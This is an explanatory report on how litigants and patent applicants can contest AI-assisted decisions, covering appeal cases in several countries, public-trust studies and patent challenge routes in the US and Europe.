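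Secrecy limits who can audit the tools. Researchers cannot normally read a judge's drafts and prompts, or a patent application before publication. Official auditors can see more, as the inspector general did when tracing errors through the patent office's internal records. Court audits are more sensitive because an auditor who reads a judge's prompts may learn how the judge was leaning before the decision. One solution is to audit only closed cases and give the auditor just the tool's output and the source documents. This would test the tool but not how the judge used it.

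The organisations with the best access often have an interest in the result. Three of the seven published British evaluations came from government bodies assessing government tools, and a supplier commissioned a fourth. The supplier's evaluation covered Magic Notes, which transcribes social workers' meetings and drafts their assessments. It reported that staff spent 48% less time on each care needs assessment. The saving may be real, but the figure came from the staff's own estimates and there was no comparison group, so a buyer can't tell how much of it to expect.

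Sargeant wants evaluation to be a condition of deployment where possible, and wants public bodies to require tools they can audit. These bodies have the most bargaining power before they sign a contract, when a court can still insist on access to logs, notice of model updates and the right to publish its test results.

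## What can a litigant or patent applicant do about an AI-assisted decision?

A litigant can appeal against an AI-assisted decision like any other. The appeal courts that have reviewed such decisions mostly looked for a fault in the ruling itself, such as a nonexistent precedent, and some let a correct ruling stand even though the judge had misused AI. A patent applicant can contest a wrong refusal because the examiner has to give reasons. If a search tool misses prior art, however, the applicant gets the patent and has no reason to complain, so a competitor has to find the missed document and pay for a challenge.

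### How a party can find out

A party can object to the use of AI in a decision only if they know or suspect that it was used. In the Argentine province of Chubut, a judge who convicted a man of robbery left in the judgment a line from a chatbot that presented the next passage as "ready to copy and paste". The defence did not mention this in its appeal. The appeal judges noticed the line while checking something else, and wrote in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, 2025) that they would never have discovered the AI use without that line.

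Citations of nonexistent precedents are another clue that a court used AI, but not proof. In the property dispute from Vijayawada, India, the losing side complained that it could not find the judgments cited in the order. The High Court then asked the trial judge for a report, and she admitted that an AI tool had supplied the citations, according to TaxGuru. A litigant cannot make a judge explain where the citations came from, but can ask an appeal court to require an explanation.

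A party can use the decision and the case file to check whether the precedents exist, whether they contain the quoted words and whether the facts match the exhibits. The party may want to save a copy of the decision first, because a court may replace a faulty order, as happened in Mississippi. Neither the decision nor the file shows the judge's prompts or what an AI summary left out. But if the judgment ignores an important witness, the party can cite the page of the transcript and argue that the court overlooked evidence, without having to prove that a model caused the omission.

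Disclosure helps more when it is detailed. A sentence saying that "AI assisted" with a judgment gives the losing party very little information. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court says judges should tell the parties that they used an AI tool, why they needed it, what its limits are, what data they used and what place this information has in the decision. They should also explain how they learned to use it properly.

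Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output will have a right to an explanation of the system's role from the organisation using it. This will probably not help litigants before December 2027, when the rules for the listed high-risk systems start to apply. Even then, litigants would first have to suspect that the court had used such a system.

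### What appeal courts have treated as the fault

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia threw out a trial court's order because it cited two cases that do not exist. A husband had obtained a divorce after giving notice by publication instead of having the papers delivered to his wife, who had moved to Texas. She asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her, and the court refused in the order that cited the fake cases. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted that order, and had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing.

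The wife had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, a Georgia appeal court normally presumes that the trial court followed the law. The appeal judges held that the false cases rebutted this presumption, and that they could not meaningfully review an order with such an obvious defect. They vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. They also imposed the maximum penalty of $2,500 on the lawyer, whose appeal brief contained 15 citations, 11 of them fictitious or irrelevant.

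The wife won a new hearing but not the case, because the judges did not decide whether the husband had searched properly. They also did not determine who or what had put the false cases in the order. Their reasoning would apply equally if someone had invented the cases without AI.

**Argentina.** Two courts disagreed about the judgment in the Chubut case. The trial judge had sentenced the man to two and a half years in prison. The main evidence was security-camera footage and an expert's comparison of it with photographs of him and his car. The chatbot's line appeared just above the section rejecting his objections to that evidence.

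In October 2025 the appeal judges in Esquel annulled the conviction on their own initiative. The judge had not disclosed the AI use in the judgment and nobody knew the prompt, so the parties could not trace the judge's reasoning. The passage also contained people's names, which suggested that the judge had broken the province's confidentiality rules for AI. The judge had evidently not checked the judgment properly before signing it, because that line was still in it. The appeal judges saw a real possibility that the judge had delegated the decision to the AI.

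The prosecutors appealed, and the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in March 2026 in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that a judge's deliberations are secret and that appeal courts may review only the reasons the judge gives. The province's AI rules are binding, but breaking them invalidates a judgment only if there is also a substantial violation of a constitutional guarantee or concrete harm to a party. The court found neither and sent the case to a new panel to decide the man's original appeal. He lost the new trial that the first panel had ordered, but his appeal could still succeed on the evidence.

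In Colombia, the mother of an autistic boy went to court to make his health insurer waive fees and pay for his transport to treatment. She won. The judge who upheld the ruling in January 2023 copied answers from ChatGPT into the judgment and said so. The Constitutional Court reviewed whether this had violated the right to due process.

The court found that the judge had used the tool improperly, because the judgment did not fully meet the court's standards of transparency and responsibility. The ruling was still valid because the judge had identified the applicable law and precedent, assessed the facts and decided the case before asking ChatGPT any questions. The court confirmed most of the ruling and extended the boy's transport. It also said that judges should not ask a general chatbot how to decide a case, but may, with care, ask it descriptive questions, such as what autism is.

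In India, the High Court upheld the Vijayawada order in January 2026 because the trial judge had applied the right legal principles, according to LiveLaw's *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Citations Doesn't Vitiate Order If Correct Law Applied*.

The losing side went to the Supreme Court. In Supreme Court of India's *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), an interim order from February, the judges called relying on fake precedents misconduct. They also told the trial court not to act on the disputed property report for the time being. In May they asked the Bar Council of India to set up an expert committee, according to Shrivastava (2026), in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments*. (Shrivastava says that a litigant had cited the fake judgments, which does not fit the trial judge's own account.)

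The Supreme Court went further in another case that July. It set aside a company tribunal's judgment on the insolvency of Essel Infraprojects for relying on fake AI-generated precedents (Thyagarajan, *Supreme Court sets aside NCLT judgment for relying on hallucinated AI-generated citations*). According to Mittal (2026) in *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct*, the court held that judgments based on such precedents are void. A judgment that cites one fake case alongside several real ones for the same point might still survive, because it may not count as "based" on the fake one.

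**South Africa.** A month later, three judges in Johannesburg dismissed an appeal in a dispute between parents over their children's schooling. The acting judge who had decided the dispute had cited at least 11 cases that were fictitious or did not fit, but the appeal judges found the outcome was right. One of them referred the acting judge to the Legal Practice Council for investigation (Broughton, 2026, *South Africa*). It is unclear whether the body that disciplines permanent judges can also discipline acting ones.

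A complaint about a judge is separate from an appeal. A complaint may lead to discipline, but it does not change who won. An appeal can sometimes also move the case to a new judge, as when the Fifth Circuit reassigned the Mississippi case in October 2026.

### Should AI use itself be a ground of appeal?

Suppose a judge gives a model the file of an eviction case and signs the draft it writes. Every precedent is real, the facts match the exhibits, and any careful judge would have ruled against the tenant. Whether this ruling should survive an appeal depends on whether signing the model's draft counts as a fault even when the outcome is correct.

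| Possible fault | Does the ruling stand? | Closest decision |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI at all | No | None; Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel came nearest, but it also relied on poor checking and non-disclosure |
| An error that affects the outcome | Yes | The South African appeal |
| Missing reasons, or reasons that nobody can review | Yes | Court of Appeals of Georgia |
| Delegating the decision | It depends on what the judge did | Corte Constitucional |

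Overturning every ruling that involved AI would be a poor rule. The tenant would get a new hearing and lose again, and judges would have a strong reason to hide their AI use. The rule would also overturn rulings in which the judge had used a chatbot only to correct punctuation.

An appeal court that looks only for errors treats human and machine mistakes alike and avoids pointless rehearings. But if the judge never checked the AI's draft, a correct ruling was correct by luck. The parties were also entitled to a properly reasoned decision from one judge and then a review of that decision. When the appeal court replaces false authorities with correct reasoning of its own, they get only the review.

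Decisions can now more easily pass a test for missing reasons, because a model can always write some. The test still works when the reasons contain something visibly false, as in Georgia.

The possible problem with the eviction ruling is best described as delegation. The tenant got the judgment of a court if the judge read the file, reached a decision and used the draft to save typing. If the judge signed the draft unread, the answer was still correct, and the wording could be identical, but it came from software that had no authority to decide the case.

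The Colombian court tried to tell these situations apart by reading the judgment in order and taking a statement from the judge. Neither is strong evidence, because a judge has an interest in saying that the decision came first, and anyone writing a judgment can put the legal analysis before the chatbot's answers.

Having the judge decide before using AI may not be a sufficient safeguard. John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li studied courts in Shenzhen, China, where judges in almost all types of civil case make an initial decision, have a language model draft the reasons for it, and then revise the draft. As Sargeant reports, Liu and Li warn of "echoes of bias", in which the model selects arguments that support the judge's first view. Judges sometimes discover that a decision is wrong when they try to write the reasons for it, and having a model draft those reasons weakens that check.

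A reasonable compromise is to ask the judge for an explanation only when the judgment gives grounds for suspicion, such as a false precedent or leftover chatbot text. The High Court did roughly this in the Vijayawada case. A judge can say which passages a tool drafted and how they checked them without revealing how they weighed the evidence. This should answer the objection Chubut's highest court would probably raise, that deliberations are secret.

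For now, an appellant should usually focus on a specific error and explain how it affected the outcome. The appellant can cite AI use as the error's likely cause, but AI use alone was not enough to invalidate the judgments in Chubut and Colombia.

### Do people think AI-assisted proceedings are fair?

Appeal courts mostly ask whether the written reasons hold up, but the public also cares how a court reached them. Joe Tomlinson and colleagues tested this in two experiments on the British tribunal that hears benefits appeals. Each participant read a description of the process either with or without AI assistance. Sargeant gives the main results:

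| Experiment | Statement about the process | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summarises the case papers (1,186 people) | The judge can make an informed decision | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| AI summarises the case papers (1,186 people) | It ensures fairness | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| AI records and summarises the hearing (1,242 people) | The judge can make an informed decision | 30.4% | 19.0% |
| AI records and summarises the hearing (1,242 people) | It ensures fairness | 23.3% | 14.5% |

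The percentages show the share of people who agreed, except in the top row, which counts only those who strongly agreed. Fairness figures for the groups without AI differed greatly between the two experiments (57.9% and 23.3%), so some of the other figures may also count only strong agreement. It is therefore safer to compare columns within a row than to compare rows.

The drop is large for a tool that only summarises papers. Many participants saw the AI as a shortcut that did not suit a judge's role. But they were reacting to a short description. Someone who had waited a year for a benefits hearing might accept an AI summary if it brought the hearing forward.

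Public reactions to judges' use of AI differ between countries. In a representative survey of 2,246 Kenyans, Brian Flanagan and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived legitimacy between decisions informed by a human law clerk and those informed by an AI clerk. In a US study of 1,800 people, participants preferred judges who did not use AI, and ratings fell most when a judge relied on it entirely. Black participants rated legitimacy and fairness somewhat higher overall than white and Hispanic participants did. The researchers suggest that some people who expect bias from human judges may see AI as a possible correction.

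A German experiment on sentencing also suggests that people compare AI with existing courts. Members of the public became more willing to accept AI after reading about unequal sentences. Bavarian judges, who already knew about the inequality, were much more sceptical of AI from the start and did not change their minds.

People may also mark down a text just because they think a machine wrote it. Jakub Harašta and colleagues showed 75 Czech lawyers and law students two legal documents, one labelled as AI-generated and the other as human-drafted. People had written both, and the researchers swapped the labels between groups. The documents averaged 4.69 out of 5 for correctness with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. Disclosing AI use could therefore make a sound judgment seem less trustworthy, but hiding it to avoid this would mean relying on people's ignorance.

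Human review seems to increase public trust in AI-assisted work. In a British study of note-taking in social care, the public trusted AI notes about as much as manual ones if a person reviewed them, but trusted unreviewed AI notes less. Researchers do not yet know how people in the UK would react if AI played a part in their own cases.

### Contesting a refused patent in the United States

Section 132 of the US patent statute requires the patent office to notify an applicant of a rejection and give its reasons. This gives the applicant something to answer. Suppose an examiner adopts an AI-generated claim chart which says that the Conestoga wagon has a steering wheel. The applicant can respond in three stages:

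1. **Reply to the examiner.** The applicant points out that the wagon document shows no steering wheel, or amends the claim. The usual deadline is three months, which the applicant can extend to six for a fee.
2. **Appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board.** This is possible once the examiner has rejected a claim twice. The applicant explains what the examiner got wrong, the examiner can respond, and the board decides.
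3. **Go to court.** The applicant can appeal to the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases. It decides legal questions afresh but accepts the board's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. Alternatively, the applicant can sue the office in a federal trial court in Virginia and bring new evidence, but must then pay the office's expenses, win or lose.

The applicant can use any of these stages without showing that the examiner used AI. The board reviews the rejection and its reasons, much as Chubut's highest court wants appeal judges to review a judgment. This works better for a false statement about a document than for a reason to combine two documents that relies on hindsight, because the applicant has to rebut that reason by arguing about what a skilled person would have done.

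The applicant also cannot see everything that influenced the examiner. Examiners record their searches in the application file, but that record does not show whether they read the whole application or relied mostly on a summary.

### Why an ASAP! notice was not a rejection

The list of documents that applicants received in the ASAP! pilot was not a notification under section 132, according to USPTO's notice of the programme. Applicants could therefore ignore it, unlike an office action, without risking abandonment of their applications. They also could not appeal the list, even if all ten documents were irrelevant.

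If the examiner later relied on a listed document to reject a claim, the applicant had the usual rights to reply and appeal.

Applicants could still harm themselves by acting on a bad list. If they narrowed a claim to avoid a document that an examiner would never have cited, they gave up part of their protection without a decision they could challenge, and a court might later hold them to the narrower wording. They therefore had reason to read the listed documents before amending, but they had to do so quickly, since a late amendment could interfere with the examiner's first office action.

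### Contesting a refused patent in Europe

At the European Patent Office, the right to be heard also protects applicants against unexpected AI-generated arguments. If a model suggests combining the 1957 convertible with the SUV's heated steering wheel, and the examiners first mention this in the refusal, they have violated that right, just as they would have if the idea had been their own.

Applicants can ask for a hearing before the examiners refuse the application. After a refusal, they have two months from notification of the decision to appeal to the office's boards of appeal, and four months from the same date to file their full grounds. The examiners can first correct the decision if they find the appeal justified. Otherwise, a board can overturn the refusal, grant the patent or send the case back. It can also order the appeal fee refunded if a serious procedural error makes a refund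 fair.

Decisions of the boards of appeal are normally final. An applicant can ask the Enlarged Board of Appeal to review one, but only for a few serious faults, such as a fundamental violation of the right to be heard. The Enlarged Board does not reconsider whether the invention was obvious.

### When the search misses prior art

Suppose the search tool misses the 1957 convertible and the office grants a patent on the car with the heated steering wheel. The applicant has won and will not appeal. Rival carmakers may have to pay for a licence or redesign their cars, and customers may pay more. None of them took part in the examination, and they cannot simply appeal against the grant. They have to use one of the routes in the table.

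| Route | Who can use it | When | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US third-party submission | Anyone | Before grant, within a limited period | Sending documents and a short explanation of each |
| US post-grant review | Anyone except the owner | Within nine months of grant | Challenging the patent on almost any ground |
| US inter partes review | Anyone except the owner | After the first nine months | Arguing that earlier patents or printed publications defeat the claims |
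| US ex parte re-examination | Anyone | At any time while the patent is enforceable | Asking the office to look again because of earlier patents or printed publications |
| US court case | Usually a company facing an infringement claim | After grant | Challenging the patent's validity |
| European observations | Anyone | After publication, while the case is open | Sending comments without becoming a party |
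| European opposition | Anyone | Within nine months of grant | Challenging the patent for all the countries it covers |
| European court case | Depends on the court | After grant | Asking a national court or the Unified Patent Court to revoke the patent |

The cheapest way to correct a search that missed relevant documents is to send them to the patent office before it grants the patent. In the United States, the first submission of up to three documents is free, and filing observations in Europe is always free. But a rival first has to notice the application among the hundreds of thousands published each year. The sender cannot argue with the examiner or appeal if the examiner ignores the documents.

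Challenges after the grant are more powerful, but the US ones can be expensive. The official fees for an inter partes review run to tens of thousands of dollars, and lawyers and experts cost far more. The patent office's director can refuse to open a review, and the challenger normally cannot appeal the refusal. A challenger who loses a review can appeal to the Federal Circuit only if the patent causes them a concrete injury. A consumer group that simply objects to a bad patent would probably not qualify.

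In a US court, anyone challenging a patent has to prove it invalid by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The Supreme Court has said that this may be easier with a document the patent office never considered, so a document that the search tool missed is especially useful to someone defending against an infringement claim.

A successful challenge also helps every other company that wants to sell the product, although only the challenger pays for it. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to act, and a small company may find a licence cheaper than a lawsuit. Many bad patents will therefore survive even if better prior art exists. An applicant who receives a wrong refusal has a strong personal reason to contest it, so the office is more likely to hear about its wrong refusals than its wrong grants.

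Challengers can use AI search too, but a tool similar to the examiner's may miss the same document, so it makes sense to search by another method as well.
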